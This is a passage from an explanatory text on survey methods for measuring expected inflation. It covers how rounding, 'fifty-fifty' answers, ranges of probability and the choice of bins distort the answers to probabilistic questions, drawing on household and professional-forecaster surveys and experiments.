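| Another unrounded number, such as 37 | 3.9 percent |

The sceptics' prediction fits the first three rows, which add up to about 7 percent.

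About half of respondents used finer steps near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5 percent did the reverse. This makes sense, because a 4 percent risk is four times a 1 percent risk, while 51 and 54 percent are practically the same. One question asked for the chance that the cost of living would rise by more than 5 percent over the next ten years. Fifteen percent of the responses were 50, 9 percent were 25 or 75, and only 1 percent were 35, 45, 55 or 65. One in a thousand was an unrounded number between 26 and 74.

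### Turning "30 percent" into an interval

Someone who says "3 percent" has probably rounded to the nearest whole number. Someone who says "30 percent" may have rounded to the nearest 1, 5 or 10, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed a way to find out in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010). They looked at how the same person answered other questions:

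| The person's other answers | Inferred rounding | What "30 percent" means |
|---|---|---|
| Include an unrounded number, such as 37 | To the nearest 1 | 29.5 to 30.5 percent |
| Are multiples of 5, including some like 35 | To the nearest 5 | 27.5 to 32.5 percent |
| Are all multiples of 10 | To the nearest 10 | 25 to 35 percent |

By the same logic, if a person only ever says 0, 50 or 100, her 50 could mean anything from 25 to 75.

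Giustinelli and colleagues later refined the method by treating the middle of the scale separately from its ends. Suppose a person answers four questions about her finances with 5, 85, 30 and 60. Under the original rule, the 5 and the 85 show that she rounds to the nearest 5 everywhere, so her 30 means 27.5 to 32.5. Under the newer rule, she rounds to the nearest 5 only near the ends and to the nearest 10 in the middle, so her 30 means 25 to 35. The newer rule also requires at least two suitable answers before placing someone in a finer category, because an interval that is too narrow may miss the person's belief, while one that is too wide still contains it.

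The method needs many answers per person. The Health and Retirement Study collected an average of 107 per respondent between 2002 and 2014, but a single binned question yields only a few percentages. Carmen's were 20, 45, 25 and 10, which suggest rounding to the nearest 5. If each is off by up to 2.5 points and they still add up to 100, her mean under the midpoint method, 4.05 percent, could be anywhere from 3.75 to 4.35 percent. These errors partly cancel out in a median over 1,200 people, so they matter more to a researcher studying individuals than to someone reading the headline figure.

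Rounding a small chance down to zero is a bigger problem for measures of uncertainty than for the mean. Suppose a forecaster sees a 3 percent chance of deflation between 0 and 2 percent, a 47 percent chance of inflation between 0 and 2 percent, a 47 percent chance of inflation between 2 and 4 percent, and a 3 percent chance of inflation between 4 and 8 percent. If he enters 0, 50, 50 and 0, his mean barely changes, but his standard deviation falls from 1.3 points to 1.0.

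Professional forecasters also seem to round their probabilities. Those who report little uncertainty often make much larger errors than their answers imply, and Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty Measures from Partially Rounded Probabilistic Forecast Surveys*, link this mismatch to rounding. After correcting for rounding, they found more uncertainty about inflation, growth and unemployment in both the United States and the euro area.

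The rule that bins must add up to 100 also favours round numbers. A respondent who enters 3 in one bin must also enter a number that isn't a multiple of 5 in at least one other bin.

### What people say about their rounding

The Bundesbank's household survey, which uses a binned inflation question, asked people directly why they rounded. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, analysed the July 2024 answers of 2,972 households. Of these, 92 percent used only multiples of 5 in the bins, and 71 percent used only multiples of 10. Anyone who had entered at least one multiple of 5 then saw a list of possible reasons, and 2,174 people chose one:

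| Main reason for rounding | Share |
|---|---|
| The rounded values are my actual expectations | 41.1 percent |
| I wanted to simplify my answer | 24.1 percent |
| I was uncertain about my answer | 14.2 percent |
| I wanted to save time | 6.6 percent |
| I am not familiar with probability | 3.7 percent |
| I would have preferred not to answer | 3.6 percent |
| I am not familiar with inflation | 2.6 percent |
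| Another reason | 4.1 percent |

These answers matter because some economists use the frequency of round numbers to measure how uncertain households are, a method Carola Binder published in 2017. The German data partly support this. People whose point forecast was a multiple of 5 gave bin probabilities with a standard deviation almost a percentage point higher than other people's, against an average of 1.6 points. But people who said they had rounded because they were uncertain showed no more uncertainty in their bin probabilities than those who gave other reasons.

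People may not know why they round, or may defend a hasty answer by calling it their real expectation. The survey also can't show whether uncertainty causes rounding. A laboratory experiment by Paul Ruud, Daniel Schunk and Joachim Winter found that it does, though the task had nothing to do with expectations. In January 2026, Dovern registered *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, a randomised trial to test this for inflation forecasts. Dovern plans to change people's uncertainty by giving them information, such as experts' forecasts, and then see whether they round their point forecasts more or less.

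### When 50 means "I don't know"

In the Health and Retirement Study, 25 percent of answers about the chance that stock funds would gain value over the next year were 50. The share of 50s was 13 percent for losing one's job and 5 percent for leaving any inheritance. A 50 is a reasonable answer about stocks, but people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin suggested in 1999 that some survey respondents answer 50 to mean that they don't know the chance. Such an answer is consistent with any chance from 0 to 100 percent. If researchers treat it as a real probability, it pulls averages towards the middle of the scale.

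Lee Lillard and Robert Willis offered another explanation in 2001. They thought people consider many possible values for the chance of an event and then report whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is closest to the most plausible one. Suppose Nadia thinks her chance of living to 75 could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. She says 50 if 35 percent seems most plausible to her, and 0 if 20 percent does.

A researcher loses nothing by discarding a particular 50 if Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin are right about it, but if Lillard and Willis are right, the researcher loses the information that the person's most plausible value lies between 25 and 75. Lillard and Willis's account also implies that many answers of 0 and 100 are as vague as a 50.

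Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, found a way to identify some of the empty answers. He used questions about a $1,000 investment in a stock fund that the Survey of Economic Expectations asked between July 1999 and March 2001. Respondents first gave the lowest and highest amounts they thought the investment might be worth in a year. A computer chose four thresholds based on the midpoint of these amounts, and the interviewer asked for the chance that the investment would be worth more than each threshold.

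For example, a person who named $600 as the lowest value and $1,100 as the highest was asked about thresholds of $500, $900, $1,000 and $1,100. She had just said that the investment wouldn't fall below $600, so her chance for "over $500" should be close to 100 percent. If she answered 50 percent, her two answers could hardly describe the same belief. For 70 percent of respondents, the first threshold was no higher than the lowest value they had named, so Gouret could run this check without assuming much about the shape of their beliefs. He also allowed for people who had used "lowest" and "highest" loosely.

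Gouret concluded that at least 65 percent of the 50s conveyed no information. That figure doesn't apply to every survey, because he concentrated on the question about the first threshold, where 50 is usually a strange answer. Respondents who answer 50 when asked whether stocks will rise at all may well be sincere.

Gouret found that 50s made up at most 70 percent of the uninformative answers he could identify. Most of the others were ordinary-looking multiples of 5. This is a problem for the approach the Health and Retirement Study took in 2008, when interviewers asked people who had given a 50 percent chance that stocks would rise whether they thought a rise and a fall equally likely or were just unsure. Researchers then dropped those who were unsure. A person who had said 40 with no more thought didn't get the follow-up question and stayed in the data.

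Respondents can't enter 50 in every bin of a binned question, because their answers must add up to 100. Someone with no idea what to expect might instead spread the 100 points over all the bins, or put 50 in each of two. If she chooses 0 to 2 and 2 to 4 percent, the triangular distribution that the New York Fed fits to her answers has an interquartile range of about 1.2 percentage points. That is less than half of Carmen's, so she looks confident even though she has no idea what to expect.

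In the German survey, 30 percent of households either split their probability evenly between two bins or put all of it in one. Only 16 percent of these households said they had rounded because they were uncertain, compared with 13 percent of the others. Most of them don't seem to have meant "I don't know", at least by their own account.

### When the probability is itself a range

A person may think hard about an event and still be unable to settle on one probability for it. Economists call this ambiguity. For example, someone might put the chance that a new government will still be in office in three years somewhere between 40 and 80 percent, and have no good reason to prefer 60 to 55.

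Manski accepts that ambiguity limits his own format. If people hold several probability distributions at once, the single distributions that surveys collect are "probabilistic summaries of ambiguity, much as point predictions are deterministic summaries of uncertainty". One answer to a percent-chance question can therefore hide a range of probabilities.

Manski and Molinari tested how common such ranges are with 552 members of the American Life Panel. Each gave their percent chance of living to 75 and then said whether the number was exact or rounded. Of these, 264 called it exact. The other 288 were then asked what number or range they had in mind, and 248 named a range, with an average width of 17.6 percentage points. That average is wider than any of the intervals for "30 percent" in the table above, so the rounding method probably makes many people's beliefs look too precise.

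In 2016 the same two economists and Pamela Giustinelli asked 1,293 participants in the Health and Retirement Study, all at least 50 and without a dementia diagnosis, for the percent chance that they would develop dementia. They chose dementia partly because healthy people have no tool for estimating their personal risk of it, whereas they do for heart disease. As in the earlier test, people who said they had rounded or approximated could then give either an exact number or a range.

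Nearly half of respondents had a range in mind when they gave a percentage. Across the module's questions on dementia and long-term care, the typical range was 20 points wide, but a tenth were at least 80 points wide and so conveyed almost no information. About 30 percent of the people who gave ranges named one that didn't include their own first answer, so researchers can't assume that a stated percentage is the middle of a person's range, or even inside it.

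The module also asked some people for their chance of entering a nursing home, and others for their chance of buying long-term care insurance. Far fewer gave ranges when asked to suppose they knew whether they would develop dementia. This suggests that the ranges reflected missing information and weren't just a vague way of speaking.

Surveys can easily let people give a range for the probability of a single event, but ranges are more awkward with bins because the range for one bin limits the others. Suppose Carmen thinks the chance of inflation between 8 and 12 percent could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent, with any change offset in her 2-to-4 bin. Her mean under the midpoint method then runs from 3.35 to 4.75 percent. The SCE form requires her to pick one set of numbers, and the bank measures her uncertainty as if she were sure of them.

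### Small chances and weak numeracy

The teenagers overstated their risk of dying before age 20, which was about 0.4 percent, and neither rounding nor "fifty-fifty" answers explain this. A group of 50s could have raised the average, but Manski reports a median answer of 10 percent, so at least half of the teenagers gave a figure 25 or more times too high. They gave largely sensible answers about other events, such as finishing school and having a job at 30, so they weren't simply unable to use the scale.

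Older people may also overstate small chances. In the dementia study, the first answers that people later revised tended to be too high when the chance was very small and too low when it was large.

Overstating small probabilities could badly distort the results of a binned question, because it asks about several unlikely outcomes at once. Suppose a respondent thinks the chance of inflation of 12 percent or higher is 0.4 percent but enters 10 percent, taking the extra points from her 2-to-4 percent bin. If the open-ended bin has a midpoint of 14 percent, the mean inflation rate calculated from her answers rises by about 1 percentage point.

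Some of these errors may come from weak numeracy. Giustinelli and colleagues found that people with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less. People in their fifties and people over 80 rounded more than those in between. In the dementia study, more educated people were again less likely to round, but they were more likely to have a range in mind, so a range, unlike a round number, may be a sign of careful thought.

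In the German survey, the few people who said they rounded because they were unfamiliar with probability had standard deviations 0.4 points above average. Some of the uncertainty about inflation measured from their answers may be confusion about the question. The SCE's weights could magnify this kind of error because they give more influence to answers from less educated people.

Surveys can make the task easier, but the answers become less precise. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes an Indian survey in which people practised on training questions, then put up to ten beans on a plate to show how likely they were to reach a certain age. Respondents didn't have to work with percentages, but they had to round their answers to the nearest 10 percent.

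### Answering more than once

SCE respondents have up to a year to learn the scale, but they may keep rounding anyway. Giustinelli and colleagues compared people's answers to the same twelve questions in interviews two years apart. Between 41 and 44 percent of people stayed in the same rounding category, and about 80 percent stayed in the same category or moved to the next one. If people's categories in 2002 and 2004 had been unrelated, about 30 percent would have matched by chance, so people do tend to keep their rounding habits, but the tendency is fairly weak.

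Dovern and Glas compared the same people's answers one month apart. About 90 percent used the same share of multiples of 5 both times, but about 85 percent would match by chance when 92 percent of people use nothing but multiples of 5, so the match rate is limited evidence of habit. Only about one in five people had the same standard deviation both times, so their stated beliefs changed far more than their way of rounding.

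Taking part in a survey may also change what people believe. Someone who struggles with the inflation question in January may pay more attention to the next news report about prices and feel surer of her answer in February. The probabilities she assigns to the bins would then show less uncertainty, even if nothing in the economy had changed.

The SCE's steady mix of new and experienced respondents should keep such learning from distorting changes in the monthly median, but the level of the median still depends on that mix. Learning can more easily distort the changes researchers measure when they follow individuals. To check for this, they can compare newcomers with people in their tenth month who answer at the same time, since both groups have seen the same news. But the groups could also differ because less confident people drop out sooner.

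## How the choice of bins changes the answers

Even a respondent who never rounds has to fit her beliefs into ranges chosen by the survey's designers. When researchers gave similar groups different bins, the groups reported noticeably different beliefs about inflation.

### Thirteen versions of one question

Becker and colleagues ran the main experiment in December 2021, when US consumer prices had risen by about 7 percent over the previous year. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies, and matched the sample to the population by age, sex and race. They analysed the answers of 1,279 people, about 100 for each of 13 response scales.

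One group saw the SCE's ten bins. Four groups saw scales with every bin limit moved up or down by 4 or 12 percentage points, and another four saw scales with every limit multiplied by a quarter, a half, two or four. The last four groups saw scales with the same span as the SCE's, but with bins near zero split or merged to make 6, 8, 12 or 14 bins.

Everyone filled in the bins first, so that no earlier answer about inflation could influence the probabilities they gave. They then said whether they expected inflation or deflation and gave a point forecast.

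In June 2022, when German inflation was about 7 percent, the Bundesbank tried three of the scales on 4,094 households in its regular survey. About a third saw the SCE's bins, a third saw those bins moved up by 4 percentage points, and a third saw the 14-bin scale.

### Moving the scale up or down

The American groups that saw the SCE's scale and the four shifted ones gave these answers:

| Centre of the scale | Closed bins cover | Bins for deflation | Average probability of deflation | Average implied mean | Median point forecast |
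|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −24 to 0 | 9 of 10 | 35.7 percent | −0.32 | 5 |
| −4 | −16 to 8 | 7 of 10 | 18.4 percent | 4.31 | 6 |
| 0 (the SCE) | −12 to 12 | 5 of 10 | 9.3 percent | 5.56 | 6 |
| 4 | −8 to 16 | 3 of 10 | 5.9 percent | 6.59 | 7 |
| 12 | 0 to 24 | 1 of 10 | 3.0 percent | 8.15 | 7 |

People who saw the scale centred on −12 gave deflation about twelve times as much probability as people who saw the scale centred on 12. But when asked next to choose between inflation and deflation, only 4 of the 99 people who had seen the lowest scale chose deflation.

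The implied means exaggerate the effect of the bins on people's answers. On the lowest scale, a single open bin, "0 percent or higher", covers all positive inflation. Becker and colleagues treated this bin as ending at 8 percent, so nobody's mean could exceed 4 percent under the midpoint method. They considered a person with fixed, bell-shaped beliefs centred on 8 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Even if the bins had no influence on her answers, her implied mean would be 8.1 percent on the SCE's scale and 4.0 percent on the lowest one.

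The probabilities of deflation don't have this problem, because zero is a bin limit on all five scales. They still range from 3 to 36 percent.

The smaller shifts are more relevant because no real survey would use nine bins for deflation. Moving the scale down by 4 points doubled the probability respondents gave to deflation. Moving it up by 4 points lowered that probability from 9.3 to 5.9 percent, but with only about 100 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. In the much larger German survey, the same upward shift lowered it from 7.1 to 3.7 percent, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

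One explanation is that people take the scale as a hint about what is normal. In 1985 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues showed that shifting the ranges in a question can change people's answers, even when people only have to pick one range. Suppose a form asks how often you skip breakfast, and the options run from "never" to "more than twice a month". You might conclude that skipping it every week is unusual, and adjust your answer. Similarly, a respondent who knows little about inflation could reasonably assume that the central bank put the most likely values in the middle.

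People may also just prefer the middle of a scale, a habit psychologists have known about since 1910. That preference changes the answers they enter on the form but not their expectations of inflation, which do change if they take the bins as a hint.

Judging by their point forecasts, few people seem to have changed their minds about inflation after seeing the bins. Someone who had learned from the bins that 12 percent inflation was normal should have used that knowledge in her point forecast a minute later. The differences between the groups' point forecasts were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. With the most extreme answers removed, the average rose from 6.0 percent after the lowest scale to 7.4 percent after the highest, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

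As evidence that respondents take the scale as a hint, the researchers note that moving it down by 12 points lowered the average implied mean by 5.9 points, while moving it up by 12 raised the mean by only 2.6. A simple preference for the middle should shift the mean about equally in both directions, whereas a person who weighs the hint against what she already knows might respond more to a scale further from her own view. But the open bin on the lowest scale would lower many people's means anyway, so the difference is weak evidence.

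The scale hardly affected answers to the inflation-or-deflation question, which suggests that simple questions may be less prone to distortion. In *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Expectations*, Comerford also found, using data on 117,000 SCE respondents, that the binned answers suffered from biased reporting and selective nonresponse, while answers to a simple verbal question in the same survey did not.

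### Stretching the scale

When Becker and colleagues stretched or shrank the SCE's bins, people's uncertainty changed with them. Both uncertainty and disagreement are standard deviations here.

| Width of the bins | Closed bins cover | Average number of bins used | Average implied mean | Uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the SCE's | −3 to 3 | 5.9 | 2.61 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
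| Half | −6 to 6 | 6.8 | 4.55 | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| Same as the SCE's | −12 to 12 | 6.4 | 5.56 | 3.08 | 3.48 |
| Double | −24 to 24 | 6.3 | 6.23 | 6.08 | 6.34 |
| Four times | −48 to 48 | 6.4 | 10.98 | 8.85 | 11.55 |

The number of bins people used explains most of this. A person who thinks inflation will be somewhere between 0 and 8 percent needs three bins on the SCE's scale, two when the bins are twice as wide, and only one when they are four times as wide. People should therefore have used fewer bins as the bins got wider, but they used about six on every scale. The pattern was the same when the researchers left out everyone who used only one bin or all ten.

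When the bins were made twice as wide, average uncertainty almost exactly doubled. The same thing would happen if people entered the same percentages in the same boxes regardless of width, because each person's standard deviation would double. But the average implied mean rose by only 0.7 points, so people were paying attention to the numbers beside the boxes. They seem to have found the part of the scale where they expected inflation to be, then filled in about as many boxes around it as they would have on any other form.

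Wider bins also record people's beliefs less precisely, which slightly raises measured uncertainty even if people answer perfectly. This effect is much too small to explain the result. For a person with bell-shaped beliefs centred on 8 percent and a standard deviation of 3 points, doubling the bin widths would raise measured uncertainty only from 3.5 to 3.6. The results from the narrowest scale are less reliable. Its top bin starts at 3 percent, and most people at the time expected higher inflation than that, so its low mean and low uncertainty depend heavily on the width assumed for that bin.

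The researchers therefore also compared the total probability people gave to the same range on different scales. People gave inflation between −8 and 8 percent a 68 percent chance on the SCE's scale, 61 percent with bins twice as wide and 53 percent with bins four times as wide. Halving the bin widths did not clearly change the probability people gave to inflation between −4 and 4 percent, so not every comparison fits this pattern.

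### Splitting and merging bins

Stretching a scale changes both its span and the number of bins in any given range. To isolate the effect of the number of bins, Becker and colleagues kept the span of the SCE's scale and changed only the divisions near the middle.

| Range of inflation | On the SCE's scale | On the altered scale |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 percent | 2 bins, 13.0 percent | 4 bins, 17.3 percent |
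| −2 to 2 percent | 2 bins, 13.0 percent | 6 bins, 20.5 percent |
| −4 to 4 percent | 4 bins, 34.5 percent | 2 bins, 26.6 percent |
| −8 to 8 percent | 6 bins, 68.5 percent | 2 bins, 58.9 percent |

In each comparison, people gave the range more probability when it had more bins. Only the first difference could fairly easily be due to chance. In Germany, splitting the two bins nearest zero into six raised the probability people gave to inflation between −2 and 2 percent from 5.7 to 8.8 percent, an increase of about half, as in the United States.

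This is partition dependence, the tendency to give a range more total probability when it is split into more bins. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described the underlying pattern, in which the probabilities people give to the parts of an event usually add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. For example, a driver might say there is a 10 percent chance that her car will break down this year. If someone asks her separately about the battery, the tyres, the engine and everything else, her answers may well add up to 20 percent, because each question brings to mind a problem she hadn't considered.

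People might also start from an even spread over the bins and adjust it too little. An even spread would give the range from −2 to 2 percent a 20 percent chance on the SCE's scale and 43 percent on the 14-bin scale. A respondent who believes the chance is 10 percent and moves nine-tenths of the way from the even spread to her belief would answer 11 percent on the first scale and about 13 percent on the second. Most people must move far from the even spread, though, because half of the SCE's bins are for deflation and Americans gave those bins a total of only 9 percent of the probability.

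Partition dependence is a particular problem for the SCE because its bins are narrowest around zero. A scale with only 4-point bins would have two bins between −4 and 4 percent, where the SCE has four. Respondents put 34.5 percent of the probability in this range when they used the SCE's bins, compared with 26.6 percent when they used the evenly spaced ones. A central banker who saw the higher figure could conclude that the public was fairly confident of low inflation, even though about 8 points of that figure came from the choice of bins.

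This illusion of anchored expectations affects the probability assigned to inflation near zero much more than the average implied mean. That average was between 5.4 and 5.6 percent on all four scales with split or merged bins, almost the same as on the SCE's scale. The New York Fed's headline figure, a median of implied means, is therefore probably less sensitive to how the middle of the scale is divided than to where the scale is centered.

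Uneven bins can also give a person's distribution a second peak that she may not have intended. One American put 10 percent on inflation of 2 to 4 percent, 15 percent on 4 to 8, 45 percent on 8 to 12 and 30 percent on "12 percent or higher". Her percentages have a single peak, but 10 percent over a 2-point bin is 5 percent per point, while 15 percent over a 4-point bin is only 3.75. On a chart that adjusts for bin width, her distribution therefore falls after 4 percent before it rises again. The same thing happened to 112 of the 1,279 respondents.

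### Who is affected

Becker and colleagues found little evidence that the scale had less effect on people who know more about the economy. They checked this for people with a college degree, people who knew the Federal Reserve's inflation target, and people who did well on three questions about interest, inflation and shares.

There were a few exceptions. On the scale centred on −12, the extra probability of deflation was about 15 points smaller for people with a degree. People with better financial knowledge also reacted less to the widest bins. The researchers tested many such combinations, so a few would probably have stood out by chance. But groups of 100 are too small to rule out that education gives moderate protection. People who knew the inflation target felt more certain of their binned answers but were not clearly less affected by the bins.

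The American participants may not be typical of people who answer the SCE. Krüger and Pavlova counted the bins used in about 97,000 SCE answers from January 2014 to March 2020. People used an average of 4.4 bins for one-year inflation, about 13 percent used only one, and 39 percent used an open bin. In the experiment, the 101 people who saw the same scale used an average of 6.4 bins. One of them used a single bin, and 84 used an open one.

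Some of this difference must come from the high inflation of late 2021, but some participants may also have filled in boxes without much thought, as 28 of the 101 used all ten. The German results make it less likely that carelessness explains the effect of the bins. Those households answered their central bank's regular survey, and their average uncertainty was about a third lower than the Americans', yet the choice of bins still changed their probabilities by similar proportions.

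### Which answers are right?

In the experiments, groups given different scales gave different answers, so at least some of the answers must be distorted. The experiments can't show which scale comes closest to people's beliefs, because nobody can observe those beliefs directly.

Becker and colleagues suggest narrowing this down by assuming that the average answer lies between the centre of the scale and what people believed before they saw it. Under the midpoint method, the average implied mean was 8.3 percent on the scale centred on 12 and 6.8 percent on the scale centred on 4. If the first scale raised answers towards 12 and the second lowered them towards 4, people's prior beliefs must have averaged from 6.8 to 8.3 percent.

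The same method gives an average of 5.9 percent for the SCE's own scale, which would therefore be about 1 to 2.5 points too low. The median and trimmed average of the point forecasts from the two shifted groups fall between 6.8 and 8.3 percent, which fits this conclusion. But the point forecasts from people who saw the SCE's scale are slightly lower, with a median of 6 percent. The assumption is also strong, as the researchers acknowledge, and it could hold for every person without holding for the average.

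In a laboratory, researchers can at least compare the answers with what actually happens. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, asked some participants for probabilities on preset ranges and others for several point predictions, which were then converted into a distribution. People who used the preset ranges gave distributions that were too narrow, which overstated their certainty. But participants who knew little about the subject were more accurate with the ranges than without them, apparently because they used the limits as clues. Well-placed ranges might therefore improve uninformed answers, but a survey of beliefs would then record some of the designer's knowledge as the public's.

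### When inflation moves and the bins don't

Economists often care more about changes in expectations than about their level. If the bins made everyone's answer 1 point too low every month, the error would cancel out when they subtracted one month from the next. In general,

change in answers = change in beliefs + change in the bias.

The bias probably depends on what the respondent believes. Suppose her answers always imply a figure a fifth of the way from her belief to the centre of the scale, which is zero in the SCE. If she expects 3 percent inflation, her answers imply 2.4 percent. If she expects 8 percent, they imply 6.4 percent, so a 5-point rise in her expectation appears as a 4-point rise. If the scale were centred on 4 percent instead, her answers would imply 3.2 percent in the first case, which is too high, and 7.2 percent in the second, which is too low.

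Her answers could also change when the inflation rate she expects doesn't. If news coverage makes her more confident that inflation will be 5 percent, she might rely less on the form and move her answer only a tenth of the way to the centre. Her implied mean would then rise from 4 to 4.5 percent. Differences between answers still give some information, especially when they are large, but they don't remove the effect of the bins. In the version of their study published in 2026, Becker and colleagues warn that binned questions "may generate spurious changes in reported inflation uncertainty".

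The SCE's bins are centred on zero. Between 2017 and 2019, respondents put less than 7 percent of their probability in the bin for inflation of 12 percent or higher, but in March 2022, during the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, they put more than a fifth of it there. The New York Fed kept the same bins throughout, so respondents answered the same question before and after the surge. But if people's answers move towards the centre of the scale, as they did in the experiments, the survey probably understated how far expectations rose.

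Armantier and colleagues report that the share of households expecting deflation in the medium and long term rose sharply during the surge. New York Fed researchers ran two special surveys for *The Curious Case of the Rise in Deflation Expectations* and found an explanation other than the form of the question. People who expected deflation were more likely to think that prices would return towards their earlier levels, and they were generally more optimistic.

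That explanation is plausible for the increase, because the bins for deflation had been there all along. The bins may still have made the level too high. They could also account for part of the increase, if people who became less sure about inflation spread their probability over more bins.

Moving a survey's bins to keep up with inflation changes the answers, which is one reason some researchers prefer scales centred on each person's own forecast.

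### Professional forecasters

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has changed its bins several times, and the changes show that the choice of bins affects experts' answers too. In early 2014, the survey halved the width of its bins for one measure of inflation, the GDP deflator, from 1 percentage point to half a point. Forecasters who had spread their probability over four bins should then have needed about eight to cover the same range. Glas and Hartmann found that they used about five on average, and their measured uncertainty dropped.

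The fall in measured uncertainty about the GDP deflator in 2014 probably came from the change in bins, not from greater confidence among forecasters. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, compared it with uncertainty about the core consumer price index and the core PCE index, which both leave out food and energy. The same survey asks for probabilities on these two measures of inflation, and their bins did not change. Measured uncertainty about both stayed roughly level in 2014, while uncertainty about the GDP deflator fell abruptly in the quarter when its bins changed. It is hard to think of an event that would make experts surer about the GDP deflator but not about the other two measures.

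Knüppel and Pavlova then estimated the size of the effect with the formula

new standard deviation / old standard deviation = (new width / old width)^γ.

If γ is 0, as most studies of these forecasters have assumed, the width of the bins doesn't affect measured uncertainty. If γ is 1, forecasters fill in the same number of bins whatever the width, so halving the widths halves their measured uncertainty. For example, a forecaster who always puts 20, 65 and 15 percent in three neighbouring bins has a standard deviation of 0.59 points with 1-point bins and 0.29 with half-point bins. The estimate of γ was 0.56, so halving the widths cut measured uncertainty by about a third. In the American household experiment it fell by 40 percent. The settings are too different for a close comparison, but the professionals don't look much less sensitive to bin width than the households.

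Bin widths also complicate comparisons between countries. For most of the period from 1999 to 2017, the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters used bins half as wide as those in the American survey. Forecasters in both surveys used a similar number of bins, so the Europeans looked more certain. The usual mismatch between forecasters' errors and their stated uncertainty was also greater in Europe, which economists might take as a sign of overconfidence. When Glas and Hartmann merged the European bins into American-sized ones, the difference between the two surveys shrank but remained sizeable. When they instead assumed that Europeans would have filled in the same number of wider bins, the difference largely disappeared.

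Knüppel and Pavlova used their estimate to correct the American survey's record, assuming that the effect they had measured in 2014 also applied at other times and to forecasts of economic growth. The original figures show a marked fall in uncertainty about inflation in early 1992, when the survey narrowed its bins from 2 percentage points to 1. In the corrected figures, forecasters were at most slightly less certain before the change than after it.

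The correction also changes measured uncertainty during the pandemic. In the second quarter of 2020, the survey widened most of its bins for economic growth, to as much as 6 points, because lockdowns were causing very large swings in output. Measured uncertainty about growth rose sharply. After the correction, it still reached a record but rose considerably less. For inflation, the corrected figures show above-average uncertainty since 2020, which the half-point bins had hidden. Even these figures may be too low for 2022, when forecasters put so much probability in the top open bin that their measured uncertainty depended largely on what researchers assumed about that bin.

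## Alternatives to fixed bins

Survey designers have to choose a binned question's ranges before respondents say what they expect. Researchers have tried several formats in which each respondent's own answers set the ranges. Compared with the SCE's bins, most of these formats produce higher expected inflation, less uncertainty and far less deflation. These differences don't show which format is better, so researchers have had to judge the formats by indirect tests.

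### Bins centred on each person's forecast

The smallest change is to keep the SCE's ten bins and their widths but shift them for each respondent. Respondents first say whether they expect inflation or deflation and give a rate, and the software centres the bins on that rate. For a respondent who says 3 percent, the limits between bins are −9, −5, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 15 percent. For one who says 8 percent, the limits are 5 points higher, from −4 to 20 percent. Turkey's central bank has used similar scales because Turkish inflation is too high and volatile for a fixed scale around zero.

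Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*, tested moving the scale for German households during the high inflation of 2022 and 2023. In one experiment they moved it by the same amount for everyone in a group, and in another they centred it on each person's point forecast. They concluded that both changes improved the answers, and that the personal scales improved them more.

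*Using point forecasts to anchor probabilistic survey scales* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2024) gives the detailed results for the personal scales. The experiment ran from 15 February to 1 March 2023, according to the entry Glas (2024) made under the same title in a public trial registry.

| | SCE's bins | Bins centred on own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 2,123 | 1,426 |
| Average point forecast | 7.7 percent | 7.7 percent |
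| Average implied mean | 5.9 percent | 7.1 percent |
| Average standard deviation | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Average number of bins used | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| People who used an open bin | 32 percent | 10 percent |
| People who left an empty bin between two they used | 12 percent | 3 percent |
| People whose percentages had more than one peak | 9 percent | 3 percent |
| Correlation between implied mean and point forecast | 0.29 | 0.93 |

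Respondents used the open bins less, which is a clear gain. Fewer of them left gaps or gave two peaks, which suggests that the personal scales confused them less. They also rated the question no harder than the usual one.

The higher correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can pass the consistency check without thinking about probabilities. Suppose someone always puts 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent in the four middle bins without reading the numbers beside them. Her implied mean is zero on the SCE's scale, whatever she expects, but it equals her point forecast on a personal scale, which is centred on that forecast. People still favour the middle of a personal scale, which pulls their answers towards their own forecast instead of towards zero.

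The layout may also explain part of the lower uncertainty, because narrower bins make people look more certain, as they did in the stretching experiments. People used about three bins on both scales, but for someone who expects 8 percent inflation, the bins around her forecast are 4 points wide on the SCE's scale and 2 points wide on her own scale.

The results from June 2022 also suggest that the layout of the bins can partly explain a better match with point forecasts. Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2023), in *Households' Probabilistic Inflation Expectations in High-Inflation Regimes*, compared the SCE's bins with the same bins moved up by 4 points. The correlation with point forecasts was 0.46 on the original scale and 0.63 on the higher one. On the higher scale, people put about 8 points more probability on inflation between 4 and 8 percent, less on the ranges on both sides, and no more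 on inflation of 12 percent or higher. This is not the general upward shift we would expect if the original scale had simply kept people from expressing high expectations. The higher scale was centred at 4 percent and divided the range from 4 to 8 into two bins instead of one, and either feature could have led people to put more probability there.

About 9 percent of respondents in the 2023 experiment expected deflation, but a coding error made their answers unusable, so the experiment can't show how personal scales work for people who expect deflation.

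Centring the scale also leaves the bin widths unchanged. A person who expects 40 percent inflation would see bins 2 points wide around her forecast, when she may need bins of 10 points or more. In a later trial, Becker, Duersch and Eife (2024, *Personalized Response Scales in Inflation Expectations Surveys*) asked some participants for the lowest and highest rates they thought possible and built the bins from those answers.

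### Low, medium and high scenarios

Another format does away with bins. The respondent names a low, a medium and a high inflation rate, then divides 100 points among them according to how likely each one is. Carmen might name 1, 4 and 10 percent and give them 25, 60 and 15 points. Her mean is then

0.25 × 1 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 = 4.15.

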